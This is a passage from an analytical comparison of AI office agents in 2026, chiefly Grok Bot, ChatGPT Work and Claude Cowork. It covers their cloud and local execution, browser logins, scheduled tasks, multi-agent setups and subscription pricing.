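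The desktop app for Mac and Windows could run a task in the cloud or locally. A local task could work with files and programs on the user's machine and had a built-in browser. It could also operate other software in the background through computer use, including as part of a Scheduled Task. OpenAI gave this desktop version to every customer, including Free plan users, who did not get the cloud version.

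OpenAI also updated its Chrome extension so that people could use ChatGPT from a sidebar in their usual browser. It had scheduled Atlas, its separate browser, to shut down on 9 August.

At launch, tasks that customers started on the web did not appear in the desktop app. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of this arrangement and considered it unclear. A week after launch, on 16 July, OpenAI made cloud conversations available on all of a customer's devices. Local conversations stayed on the computer where they had started, and Shlok found no way to move one to the cloud. A user who began a job locally therefore had to leave that computer running, even though the same product offered a cloud machine.

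ChatGPT Work can pass parts of a complex job to sub-agents (temporary helpers that the main agent directs), according to *ChatGPT Work*, Chico State's help page for students and staff. But Shlok thought the product still lacked an agent above individual tasks and projects to coordinate them.

On 23 July, OpenAI began giving Enterprise and Edu customers a voice feature in the desktop app. Users still managed their agents, but they could now speak instead of typing to ask for an update, interrupt a task or redirect work across several agents and conversations. On 29 September, seven weeks after Grok Bot's launch, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*).

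### Claude Cowork and its move to the cloud

Anthropic started selling an office agent, Cowork, about six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, but for most of that time Cowork ran on the customer's own computer. The first version, in January, was a research preview for Max subscribers with a Mac, where it ran in an isolated virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Pro subscribers got access four days later, scheduled tasks arrived on 25 February, and the general release for Mac and Windows followed on 9 April.

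In March, Anthropic added Dispatch, which let people send instructions to Cowork from their phones. The work still happened on their desktop computer, and as TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Cowork support for mobile apps* (2026) pointed out, Dispatch worked only while that computer was awake. Scheduled tasks had the same limitation.

Anthropic removed this limitation on 7 July. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives the example of preparing for a client meeting on Monday. At 6 am, Claude reads the email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes a briefing and drafts a follow-up email without sending it. None of the user's devices has to be online. If Claude needs a decision, it sends a question to the user's phone, where the user can also change the instructions.

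Android Authority reported that Cowork sessions now ran in the cloud by default. This was a beta that Anthropic was releasing over several weeks, first to Max subscribers and then to other plans. Anthropic's release notes don't record when each of the other plans received it, so some customers may still have had only the desktop version in mid-August.

Customers could keep their work on their own computers by choosing a setting called "Only on your computer", which Anthropic later removed. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new tasks on its individual plans ran in the cloud from 6 October, and customers could not switch back.

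Anthropic reported in July that more than 90% of Cowork use was unrelated to software development, and that business operations and content creation made up roughly half of all use. Typical jobs included reconciling a quarter's spending and turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates with the risks marked. Customers were thus already using Cowork for the kind of work SpaceXAI intended Grok Bot to do, although Anthropic's figures don't measure how well Claude did it.

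### What Cowork could reach from the cloud

In the cloud, Cowork worked mainly through connectors and with files saved to the customer's Claude account. The Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read until July 7, when Anthropic added the ability to send email, manage calendar events, and create or update files in OneDrive and SharePoint if a company's administrators allowed it. Access to Microsoft Teams remained read-only.

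A scheduled task runs as its own Cowork session and leaves its results for the user to review. If the user has told Claude always to ask before using a certain connector, the task may wait for an answer or finish without that connector, according to *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork*, an Anthropic help page updated since August. In the second case, a Monday briefing could arrive on time but without the sales figures.

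Cowork's cloud version was weaker than ChatGPT Work's on websites without a connector. Claude could place the supplier's order, but only through a browser on the customer's own computer. AInauten's *Shut Those Laptops! Anthropic Puts Its Claude Cowork Agent on Your Phone* (2026) reported in July that browser control, computer use and access to local files all depended on the desktop app.

In November, Anthropic's help page still described the same dependence. A user could start a job from a phone, but Claude could use the browser only if the desktop app was open on a computer. With the laptop closed at 6 am, Claude could have worked out what to order but could not have submitted the form on the supplier's website.

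Some websites reject browsers that run in data centres, as Shlok found with ChatGPT Work, but may accept one that runs on the customer's own computer over a home or office connection. Whether this advantage outweighs having to leave a computer on depends on the websites a customer needs. Someone who mostly uses services with connectors would hardly notice either problem.

### Claude in the browser and on the screen

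Anthropic had released Claude in Chrome, an experimental browser extension, almost a year earlier, on 26 August 2025. It let Claude read pages, click and move around websites in the user's own browser, alongside the user. By December 2025 it was available to all paying customers and could work across several tabs.

The extension could also run browser tasks on a schedule. A user could approve a plan and let Claude finish the job within its limits, or record the steps of a workflow for Claude to repeat. When Anthropic introduced longer browser tasks in September 2025, it said Chrome had to stay open.

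By 18 June 2026, OpenAI had a similar recording feature, Record & Replay, in the Codex app for Mac. It let Enterprise and Edu customers demonstrate a workflow once and turn it into reusable instructions. It was not available at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had a recording feature before Grok Bot introduced "Teach a task".

On 23 March, Anthropic released a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers that let Claude control the whole desktop in Cowork. Claude could open files and click through ordinary programs without special setup. With Dispatch, someone on a train could ask Claude to use an accounting program on their home computer, if it was awake. *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's product page, says that Claude opens a browser for web tasks and takes over the screen only when it has to.

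Computer use in Cowork was thus a product for individuals that August. In November, Anthropic was still gradually rolling it out in beta to companies on its Team and Enterprise plans. The gap is odd for a product aimed at office work, since companies commonly use older programs that lack connectors.

Users of Anthropic's Cowork gave their work to one Claude and could run several tasks as separate sessions. Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can hand parts of a job to sub-agents, so a single Cowork task may well have used several copies of Claude at once. But Anthropic did not present Cowork as a team of agents, and users did not create named agents with permanent roles or watch them pass messages to each other.

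The separate sessions also shared less than a user might expect. Anthropic did not announce until 25 August that Claude's memory worked across ordinary chats and Cowork in the cloud. This shared memory was at first on by default for individuals and off for Team and Enterprise customers.

On 23 June, Anthropic had added Claude Tag, which let employees of companies on Team and Enterprise plans give Claude a task by mentioning it in a Slack conversation. This was Anthropic's nearest equivalent to an OpenAI workspace agent in Slack. Microsoft also sold an office agent, Copilot Cowork, which it had built with Anthropic and released worldwide on 16 June, according to VentureBeat.

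### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic was selling coordinated teams of agents to software developers that August through Claude Managed Agents, which it had opened as a public beta on 8 April. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* describes a set of APIs for building agents that run in the cloud, with Anthropic supplying the memory, permissions and scheduling that developers would otherwise have to build. Someone had to write software around it before an office worker could type in a request.

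A developer first defines an agent by choosing its model, instructions, tools, MCP servers and skills, then chooses where it will run. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes an isolated environment, called a sandbox, either in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's own servers. The agent does each task in a new session. The developer's choice of tools also determines whether the agent can operate a website that has no connector.

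The software that calls Claude runs outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. A log connects the two and records every model call, tool use and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that this separation keeps login credentials out of the sandbox, and that the log lets developers reconstruct a whole run. Claude can also begin reasoning before the sandbox has started.

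In May, Anthropic made it possible for one agent to lead a group of others (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The lead agent divides a job and gives each part to a specialist with its own model, instructions and tools. The specialists work at the same time on shared files. Each specialist remembers what it has done, so the lead can go back to it with a question.

In Anthropic's example, specialist agents investigate a software fault by separately searching the release history, error logs, performance data and support tickets. Netflix used the feature to look for problems that recur across the logs of hundreds of software builds. Spiral, a writing product from the company Every, uses Anthropic's Haiku model to handle incoming requests and pass the drafting to Opus. If a customer asks for several drafts, the Opus agents write them in parallel.

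Anthropic released two other features for Managed Agents alongside this one. With "outcomes", the developer describes a good result, and a separate grader checks the work against the description. The grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument can't influence it. If the work falls short, the grader identifies the problem and the agent tries again. Anthropic reported that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in its own tests, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

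The other feature, "dreaming", reviews an agent's past sessions for repeated mistakes and useful methods, then updates its memory. Developers had to request access to it. The legal AI company Harvey reported that dreaming raised its agents' completion rate about sixfold. If that rate is the share of tasks completed, the agents had previously completed at most about one task in six. The tasks were therefore hard for them, and agents that already finish most of their work could not improve by the same factor.

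### OpenAI Presence

OpenAI's Presence, launched on 22 July, was even less like a product an office worker could sign up for. OpenAI (2026) described it as a product for deploying voice and chat agents in large companies. OpenAI's engineers, or a consulting firm working with them, build each agent for a particular job, such as resolving billing problems or handling employees' IT requests. The agent gets only the information and system access its job requires. The company using the agent decides what it may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

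Before a Presence agent goes live, the company can test it on common requests and difficult cases. After launch, Codex examines conversations that went badly and suggests changes. Staff test each suggestion against the current version before they approve it. The agent can therefore improve, but under much closer supervision than a general assistant that someone corrects in a chat.

OpenAI runs its own English-language support line on Presence. OpenAI reported that the line resolved 75% of incoming issues without human help, and that Codex's suggestions had reduced handoffs to people by 15 percentage points in ten days. But according to its release notes for the same day, the line cannot connect callers to a live agent, submit a request or start an account review.

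The two descriptions may refer to different groups of callers, since the release notes are about people who call without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI did not explain the difference. Without knowing what happened to the remaining 25% of issues, it is hard to tell how many callers had their problem solved and how many gave up.

Other companies were at an earlier stage in July. The Spanish bank BBVA was exploring voice support for customers in Mexico, and SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese. OpenAI hoped to sell agents to large organisations through Presence, but a small firm considering Grok Bot could not have chosen it instead.

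### Where Codex and Claude Code fit

OpenAI and Anthropic both built their office agents on coding agents they already sold. Codex and Claude Code write and debug software, run tests and work through large collections of code. In July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app but gave Codex its own view and history. More than 5 million people were using Codex each week, and over 1 million of them also used it for work outside software development, which helps explain why OpenAI built ChatGPT Work on the same technology. Anthropic likewise described the first version of Cowork as bringing Claude Code's abilities to other office work. Although the office and coding agents share much of their technology, a bookkeeper would normally choose ChatGPT Work or Cowork, and a programmer Codex or Claude Code. In October, Anthropic moved Cowork fully to the cloud for individual customers.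 It has since directed those who want new tasks to run only on their own computer to Claude Code, even for work other than coding.

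## Were an always-on team and a computer of its own new?

SpaceXAI introduced Grok Bot as a team of always-on agents with their own computer. None of those features was new in August 2026. OpenAI had launched an agent with its own virtual computer in July 2025, and by the time Grok Bot appeared, both OpenAI and Anthropic sold agents that kept working with the customer's laptop shut. Grok Bot did have one practical advantage on launch day, because it could work on a website that required a login while the customer's own computer was off. Neither rival officially supported this in its main office product, though OpenAI largely closed the gap two weeks later.

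The table shows what the companies had documented for these products around 11 August 2026. "Not documented" means the company described no such feature, though the product may still have had it.

| Claim | Grok Bot | OpenAI: ChatGPT Work | Anthropic: Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works while the user is away | Yes | Yes, on most paid plans | Yes, in a beta that began with Max |
| Several agents together | Permanent, named Bots that message each other | Temporary sub-agents; permanent team not documented | Permanent team not documented |
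| A computer of its own | One per user, with a browser that stays signed in | Saved workspace and a cloud browser for public pages | Cloud workspace; browser only on the user's computer |
| Routines taught by demonstration | Yes, released gradually | Yes, in the Codex app for Mac | Yes, in Claude in Chrome; in the cloud, not documented |
| Services with no API or MCP | Yes, in the cloud | Public sites in the cloud, others on the user's computer | Only through the user's computer |

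### Always-on work

An always-on agent can work while the user is away and keeps its state between conversations. All three products could run a scheduled job with all the user's devices switched off, and OpenAI offered this to more of its customers than SpaceXAI did. Grok Bot was limited to three plans until 21 August, when SpaceXAI added SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the standard Cursor Teams plan, according to its *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026).

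Grok Bot kept more between jobs than Cowork did. By October, Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* told customers that working files disappeared at the end of a cloud session unless Claude had delivered them. A Bot could return to a half-finished spreadsheet in its workspace, while a Cowork user had to make sure Claude delivered the file before the session ended. Like Grok Bot, ChatGPT Work saved its workspace.

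Grok Bot could also check for new work more often. In September, McAteer's support Bot checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* listed a maximum of one run an hour for recurring tasks on paid plans, with limits of five active tasks on Plus and fifteen on Pro. SpaceXAI allowed routines to run five minutes apart that month. The limits in August may have been different.

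The cloud computer was available around the clock, but few customers' plans were likely to cover a Bot working on it all day. SpaceXAI warned in November that an hourly schedule could use up a week's allowance in a day.

### Several agents together

ChatGPT Work could already split a job among sub-agents when Grok Bot appeared. Cowork could do so by November at the latest, when Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* described Claude splitting complex work among several sub-agents running at once. In May, OpenAI's *Codex app* had offered another arrangement, in which a user ran several coding conversations in parallel and coordinated them personally.

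A user can ask a Bot what it learned about a supplier a month earlier, but can't go back to a sub-agent in the same way. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented permanent helpers like Bots in ChatGPT Work or Cowork that August.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sold parts of this in other products. OpenAI's workspace agents were permanent but did not form a team. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents came closer to SpaceXAI's chief of staff and specialists, but customers needed a programmer to set them up. SpaceXAI's app let an office worker set up a similar arrangement by sending messages.

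It is harder to tell whether a permanent team does better work than one agent with temporary helpers. At launch, SpaceXAI offered only its employees' impressions as evidence. Vincent, who works on growth, compared using Grok Bot to having an octopus's eight arms. That suggests Vincent found the team convenient, but it doesn't show that the team worked more accurately or faster than a single Bot would have.

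### A computer of the agent's own

Thirteen months before Grok Bot, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that worked on "its own virtual computer", with a browser and a command line. Users could take over the browser to log in to a website, schedule a finished task to repeat every week and get a phone notification when the work was done. It was available on the Plus, Pro and Team plans. It was a single agent with no team, and Plus customers got only 40 requests a month, but it had most of what SpaceXAI later meant by a computer of its own.

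OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT agent. By about mid-August 2026, its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, listed the product as no longer available and directed customers to ChatGPT Work. For a time, the replacement was worse at handling logins. In July, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser worked only on public pages. It could not sign in, use a password manager or complete a payment, and the task stopped if a website required any of these.

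In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one customer wrote that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue once the site required a login. Another signed in manually in the cloud browser, but the agent still refused to use the page.

In Shlok's more favourable account from the end of July, a user takes over the browser, signs in and hands control back. OpenAI may have been releasing the feature unevenly, or allowing it only on some websites. OpenAI's instructions ruled out signing in, so a customer could not have relied on the feature when Grok Bot launched.

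On 25 August, OpenAI added official support for staying signed in to users' accounts. Steffen Zahn explained in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* that the agent now stopped at a login page and showed the user a form for the password and any one-time code. The browser then stayed signed in for later tasks. OpenAI said the feature was available on the Plus and Pro plans. Grok Bot therefore led OpenAI for two weeks, with a capability that OpenAI had sold for a year and had just removed.

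Grok Bot's advantage over Cowork was more lasting. In late November, Anthropic still listed browser use among the features that needed the desktop app.

### Demonstrations, and software with no API

Both rivals already had recording features, but OpenAI's covered more software than Grok Bot's "Teach a task" and differed in where it could repeat the work. Grok Bot records only what the user does in the cloud computer's browser. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* explains that Codex records work on the user's own Mac, which can include ordinary programs as well as websites.

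Grok Bot was better suited to repeating the work unattended, because a Bot could repeat a demonstrated browser workflow from the cloud. In late August, OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* told customers to leave the computer on and the desktop app running if a task used a skill saved only on that computer. Someone who taught Codex to produce a weekly report on a laptop might therefore have to leave the laptop running for it.

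SpaceXAI's claim about services with "no clean API or MCP" describes computer use, which all three companies had. Computer use is still useful to a small business, because a client's portal may never get a connector. In one of SpaceXAI's examples from 21 August, a Bot takes in work orders and books jobs across Gmail, Slack, two other business services and a client's portal, so the owner of a repair shop, for example, doesn't have to move between them all day.

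ChatGPT Work and Cowork could click through older software installed on the user's own office computer. Cursor documented only that Grok Bot could run commands there, with the user's permission. If a company keeps its accounts in a program on one desktop computer, the rivals' dependence on that computer becomes an advantage.

### One weekly job on all three products

Suppose invoices arrive in Gmail each week, and someone must enter them in a supplier's website that has no API. The user has connected Gmail and explained the task, and wants the work done at 6 am on Monday with the laptop closed. What follows is inferred from the features documented for 11 August, not from a test.

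All three products could start the job on a schedule, if the Cowork customer already had the cloud beta. The job did not require them to react to each email as it arrived. OpenAI did not add tasks triggered by a new Gmail message for Plus and Pro customers until 25 August, according to TechDevNotes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), and Grok Bot's documented triggers at launch were events such as Slack messages.

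The agents could then read the week's invoices through a Gmail connector and collect the invoice numbers, dates and amounts. Up to this point, a customer would have seen little difference between the products.

In Cowork, Claude could prepare a table of the invoices in the cloud, but it needed the desktop app running on the user's computer to open the supplier's website. The user would find the table on Monday morning and could then open the laptop and let Claude enter the figures.

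ChatGPT Work could have opened the website from the cloud, but according to OpenAI's instructions, it would have stopped at the login page. It too could have finished the task on the user's machine, because the desktop app had a separate browser that accepted logins, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explained in July.

Grok Bot could have continued if the user had already signed in to the website and the session was still valid. If the session had expired, the Bot would have needed a person to sign in again. On 18 August, Daily Dose of Data Science's *Grok Bot Masterclass* listed passwords, one-time codes, CAPTCHAs and payment checks among the steps a Bot left to the user. The website might also have blocked an automated browser.

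Grok Bot might have stopped again before submitting the invoices, because a cautious user would require approval for that step and nobody would be awake to give it. By October, at least, an unanswered approval request from a scheduled job expired and the action did not run. To have the invoices entered by Monday morning, the user would have had to allow the submissions in advance, and any mistakes would then already be in the supplier's system.

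On 11 August, only Grok Bot could have finished this job with the laptop closed, and only if the login, the website and the approval settings all allowed it. From 25 August, ChatGPT Work could also get past the login page, though it might still pause for confirmation before submitting. A later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives reconciling invoices and updating accounting records as an example of what customers can ask for.

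The old ChatGPT agent might have managed this job in 2025. It could read Gmail through a connector, stay logged in between sessions and repeat a task weekly. Each scheduled run counted as one of a Plus customer's 40 monthly requests, so the job would have used four or five of them.

This comparison depends heavily on the laptop being closed, since a firm with an office desktop that stays on could have used any of the three.

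### The argument that Grok Bot was a new kind of product

McAteer bases the case for novelty on what the user builds with, rather than on Grok Bot having a unique feature. Someone who customises an agent such as OpenClaw works with code, configuration files and plugins. In Grok Bot, McAteer argued, the Bot itself is "the atomic unit of the program". The user gives each Bot a role in plain English, connects it to tools and combines several Bots into a larger system.

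McAteer compared this with the history of programming, in which people moved from machine code to languages such as C and then Python, leaving more of the details to the computer at each step. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that each feature already existed, because Python let many more people write programs even though it didn't let computers calculate anything new.

Grok Bot can use its rivals' products as tools. McAteer, for example, created an "Agentic Engineer" Bot with access to three coding agents and rules for choosing among them. It sends visual design work to Anthropic's Claude Code, debugging to OpenAI's Codex and simple jobs to SpaceXAI's Grok Build. When another task involves code, McAteer gives it to this Bot and doesn't have to pick a tool. The Bot's name and role also make it easier to remember which part of the system does what.

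The comparison with programming languages has limits. A line of Python means the same thing every time it runs, but a Bot may interpret its description differently next week, especially if Grok Bot's router has switched to another AI model. Programmers also try to keep the parts of a system separate, whereas Bots share files and logins. McAteer acknowledged the sharing, and the article's main verdict, that the ease of setup was what was really new, is more modest than the comparison.

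An Instagram technology blogger known as rpn was more enthusiastic. 龙 quoted rpn as saying, after several weeks of use, that Grok Bot might be the product that brought AI agents into the mainstream. Grok Bot had been public for only a day, so rpn must have had early access. The prediction is about how many people would use agents, so it could come true even if the technology was old.

### The argument that it was not, and OpenClaw

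A user on X reasonably asked whether Grok Bot was the same thing as ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork. 龙 saw the question as a sign of wider doubt about whether AI agents had all become alike. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Work vs Claude* (2026), published five weeks later, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products overlapped on research, file analysis, document creation and scheduled work. SpaceXAI was selling Grok Bot for many of the same jobs. A customer who wanted a briefing from their email every Monday could have bought any of the three and noticed few differences beyond the interface.

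OpenClaw more seriously challenges the claim that these features were new, because its users could already have an always-on agent with its own computer, although they had to provide the computer and keep it running. McAteer wrote that OpenClaw could also support teams of agents like Grok Bot's. McAteer compared OpenClaw to Linux, which offers more freedom but takes more work, and Grok Bot to a new MacBook, which is ready to use when the owner switches it on.

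Even the difference in effort was shrinking. OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the start of September, the same week as McAteer's article. New users could sign in with an existing Claude Code or Codex account and do much of the setup in a browser app by clicking or chatting. The release also included built-in support for running Codex, which users previously had to connect themselves.

After that release, the main difference was who controlled the computer. OpenClaw's users choose where to run its central program and have to maintain it. Cursor runs Grok Bot's computer for its customers, so they can't choose where it runs. According to InfoQ, early discussions of Grok Bot raised questions about where customers could run it and how much control they kept over agents that worked continuously.

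Some people considered it a good exchange. InfoQ quoted a publisher, who posts as @amuse, as saying that Grok Bot had replaced OpenClaw, another agent called Hermes and an AI model running on their own machine. This is a single post, but it supports both sides of the argument, because Grok Bot was convenient enough for the user to abandon a working setup that already did the same kind of work.

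## What did the three cost?

On 11 August 2026, an individual needed a subscription costing at least $200 a month to use Grok Bot. By 26 August a $20 subscription was enough, the same price as the cheapest ChatGPT plan with the cloud version of ChatGPT Work. The subscriptions covered only a limited amount of work, and SpaceXAI did not publish how much.

### Why the monthly prices do not compare directly

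SpaceXAI sold Grok Bot only as part of a subscription to Grok or to Cursor's code editor, so the added cost depended on what a customer already had. A programmer on Cursor's top plan paid nothing extra, while a recruiter with no use for a code editor had to buy the whole plan. ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork also came with larger subscriptions, but an office worker could more easily use their other features.

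Agent use is also metered, so each task counts against an allowance or adds to the bill according to how much computation it takes. The usual unit is the token, a short word or part of a word that the AI model reads or writes. Agents use many tokens because the model rereads much of the job at every step.

Suppose a Bot takes 100 steps to finish a job, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each step, for a total of 5 million read and 100,000 written. In August, SpaceXAI charged developers $2 per million tokens read by Grok 4.6 and $6 per million written. At those rates the job would cost $10 for reading and $0.60 for writing, or $10.60 in total, and less with a discount for text the model had already read. A customer could not calculate this cost in advance, because nobody knows how many steps a Bot will take, and SpaceXAI had not said which model the Bot would use.

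### Grok Bot's launch terms

Three plans included Grok Bot on 11 August: Cursor Teams Premium at $120 a month per seat, Cursor Ultra at $200 a month, and SuperGrok Heavy, the top Grok subscription, at $300 a month. The team plan was the cheapest per person.

Kharisma (2026), in *Grok Bot pricing 2026*, reviewed the documentation the day after the launch. Each plan included a weekly allowance of unpublished size, and further use was "billed from model and token cost". Customers could not switch to a cheaper model. The documentation also warned that Grok Bot had no spending cap of its own yet.

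Kharisma has a reason to make an open-ended bill sound alarming, because Kharisma's employer, eesel, sells a competing customer-service agent and charges per ticket. The article's quotations from the documentation are still useful. The missing cap may have mattered less than the article suggests, because Cursor customers could later limit or turn off all their extra usage, including Grok Bot's. It is unclear whether that limit already covered Grok Bot on launch day.

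According to the documentation Kharisma quoted, people with a $40 Teams Standard seat could also use Grok Bot, but only on a free trial or by paying for everything it used. Ten Standard seats cost $800 a month less than ten Premium ones, so Standard was the better buy for a team of ten that wanted only Grok Bot and used less than $800 of it a month, or about 75 of the hundred-step jobs described above.

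### How the entry price fell to $20

In August, SpaceXAI extended Grok Bot to cheaper plans in two steps before opening it to large companies. It did not cut the price of any plan that month.

| Date | Plans added, with monthly price | Cheapest plan for one person | Cheapest team seat with an allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Cursor Teams Premium ($120 a seat), Cursor Ultra ($200), SuperGrok Heavy ($300) | $200 | $120 |
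| 21 August | Cursor Teams Standard ($40 a seat), Cursor Pro+ ($60), SuperGrok Plus ($100) | $60 | $40 |
| 26 August | Cursor Pro ($20), SuperGrok ($30) | $20 | $40 |
| 3 September | Grok Enterprise and Cursor Enterprise (negotiated) | $20 | $40 |

The Cursor prices are well supported. Tech Dev Notes (2026) kept a copy of Cursor's documentation from 26 June, which lists the same seat prices as Kharisma and five times as much usage for a Premium seat as for a Standard one. Amplifying (2026) still listed individual plans from $20 and team seats from $40 on 25 September. CloudZero (2026) checked the $30 and $300 prices for Grok's own plans on 26 August. The $100 price for SuperGrok Plus is less certain because it comes from a short news item, Enterprise DNA's *xAI added a $100/month "SuperGrok Plus" tier*.

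Standard seats gained a weekly allowance on 21 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of documentation changes. Teams could now use Grok Bot for $40 a person without paying for every task. Five days later, individuals could get it with Cursor Pro or the standard SuperGrok plan, according to SpaceXAI's list of announcements.

Customers who wanted only Grok Bot could get the same usage for at least a third less by buying it through Cursor. Cursor's *Plans and billing*, in a version that predates the October changes described below, put the $20 Cursor Pro in the same usage tier as the $30 SuperGrok. Pro+ at $60 matched SuperGrok Plus at $100, and Ultra at $200 matched SuperGrok Heavy at $300.

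Grok Bot used only the larger of a subscriber's Cursor and SuperGrok allowances. Someone who paid a combined $50 a month for Cursor Pro and SuperGrok therefore got no more Grok Bot usage than someone with Cursor Pro alone.

SpaceXAI gave Grok and Cursor Enterprise customers two free weeks on 3 September, when it released new controls for large companies. Customers could invite everyone in their organisation, including people without a paid seat. SpaceXAI did not publish a price for use after the free period and directed companies to its sales staff.

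### How much Grok Bot came with a $20 plan?

Grok Bot's weekly allowance is unpublished, but one customer's figures suggest it is roughly $200. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a Cursor Pro subscriber reported $69.94 of Grok Bot usage on the dashboard when the app showed 35% of the weekly allowance used.

The subscriber was worried that Grok Bot had used up the $20 of monthly credit that Cursor Pro included for choosing particular models in the code editor. The reply on the forum was that it had not, because Grok Bot had a separate weekly allowance. If that ran out, Grok Bot would stop until the next week unless the customer had turned on extra charges, which would go on their Cursor bill.

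The reply did not confirm the $200 estimate, and the dashboard and the app may have measured usage differently. If the estimate is right, a $20 subscription included more than $800 of usage a month at SpaceXAI's rates. SpaceXAI would then have been giving away a great deal of computation to attract customers, although its costs were probably below those rates.

Even $200 a week leaves little for each run of an always-on agent. McAteer's support Bot checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes, or 672 times a week, so each check could have cost no more than about 30 cents. SpaceXAI later warned that an hourly routine might use up a week's allowance in a day, which would mean about $8 per run on a $200 allowance.

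Team customers had more reason to watch their spending. On Cursor's self-serve team plans, Grok Bot used each person's seat allowance, and extra charges were on by default. An administrator who didn't change that setting could receive a bill well above the price of the seats.

### ChatGPT Work and the shared allowance

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?*, a help page from May, lists Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $100, with five times the limits of Plus. OpenAI also sold a $200 version of Pro. Plus was the cheapest plan that let ChatGPT Work run in OpenAI's cloud.

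The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reported in July that ChatGPT Work, Codex, workspace agents and ChatGPT for Excel all drew on the same allowance. Coding in Codex therefore left less for the other three. On Cursor Pro, by contrast, coding did not reduce the Grok Bot allowance.

A task used more or less of the allowance depending on its size, its complexity and the chosen model. OpenAI's published examples of what each plan covered were coding tasks, and the company cautioned that office work might differ. Once the allowance ran out, some Plus and Pro customers could buy credits. Others had to upgrade or wait for a reset.

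The estimates OpenAI published later in the year were too broad to plan a week's work around. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that Plus customers get between 5 and 45 messages every five hours with GPT-6 Astra, and between 350 and 3,000 with the much lighter GPT-6 Luna. Those figures are for work on the customer's own computer. Cloud tasks could use more of the allowance, and weekly limits could also apply.

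Each seat on ChatGPT Business had a usage limit. An employee who reached it could continue on shared credits bought by the company, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Buying credits was optional, and administrators could set a monthly limit on their use. OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business* warned that features that needed credits could stop working if the credits ran out. A small firm could therefore keep its costs predictable, but its agents might stop before the end of the month.

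### Claude Cowork

Claude's prices for August 2026 are less certain. In 2025, Claude Pro cost $20 a month. Max cost $100 a month for about five times as much usage as Pro, or $200 for about twenty times as much. If Anthropic kept those prices, Pro subscribers could use Cowork on their own computers for $20 a month. The cloud version, which lets Claude work with the laptop closed, might not have reached Pro by 11 August. In that case, customers needed the $100 plan to use it.

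Anthropic, like OpenAI, counted use of its coding agent and its chatbot together. In 2025, Claude Code and ordinary chat shared an allowance that reset every five hours, and Anthropic added weekly limits in late August. If Cowork followed the same rules, a morning of long office jobs could leave a customer unable to chat with Claude until the afternoon. Anthropic described its larger plans as multiples of Pro, so customers could compare the plans, but a new customer could not work out from this how many contracts Claude could read in a week.

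### One person and a team of ten

The table gives the monthly price of the cheapest plan that included each agent and a usage allowance, before any extra usage. The Claude figures are 2025 prices, assumed to still apply in 2026.

| Product | One person, 11 August | One person, 31 August | Ten people, 11 August | Ten people, 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | $200 | $20 | $1,200 | $200 on separate plans, $400 on a team plan |
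| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | $20 | $20 | $200 on separate plans | $200 on separate plans |
| Claude Cowork on the user's computer | $20 | $20 | $200 on separate plans | $200 on separate plans |

At launch, a single user paid ten times as much for Grok Bot as for ChatGPT Work. That price could have been reasonable for someone who needed an agent to work overnight on websites behind a login. But OpenAI began supporting this on 25 August, and Grok Bot lost much of its advantage over ChatGPT Work. The next day, SpaceXAI extended Grok Bot to $20 plans, which removed its price disadvantage.

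A team of ten on Cursor Teams Premium paid 10 × $120 = $1,200 a month on 11 August. By the end of the month, it could switch to Standard seats for 10 × $40 = $400 a month, with a smaller allowance. Ten separate Cursor Pro plans would have cost $200 a month, but the company would have had ten bills to manage and no common administrator.

Most companies would have wanted a team plan from OpenAI or Anthropic for the same reason. In 2025, a standard team seat at either company cost $30 a month with monthly billing, or $300 a month for ten people. Those prices may have changed by August 2026. OpenAI later sold its Business plan with two kinds of seat, and the more expensive one included more use of ChatGPT Work and Codex.

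These totals don't show which product was cheapest for the work it did. The team would also need to know how much of each allowance a typical job used and how often the agent had to repeat it. A $20 plan that runs out on Wednesday can cost more than a $60 plan that lasts the week, once extra usage or an employee's time is included.

A Bot can also add to the cost of other software. One Hacker News user quoted by Kharisma pointed out that services such as GitHub and Google Workspace charge for each account. A company that gives every agent its own login to track what it does has to pay for those accounts too.

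### Complaints about access and limits

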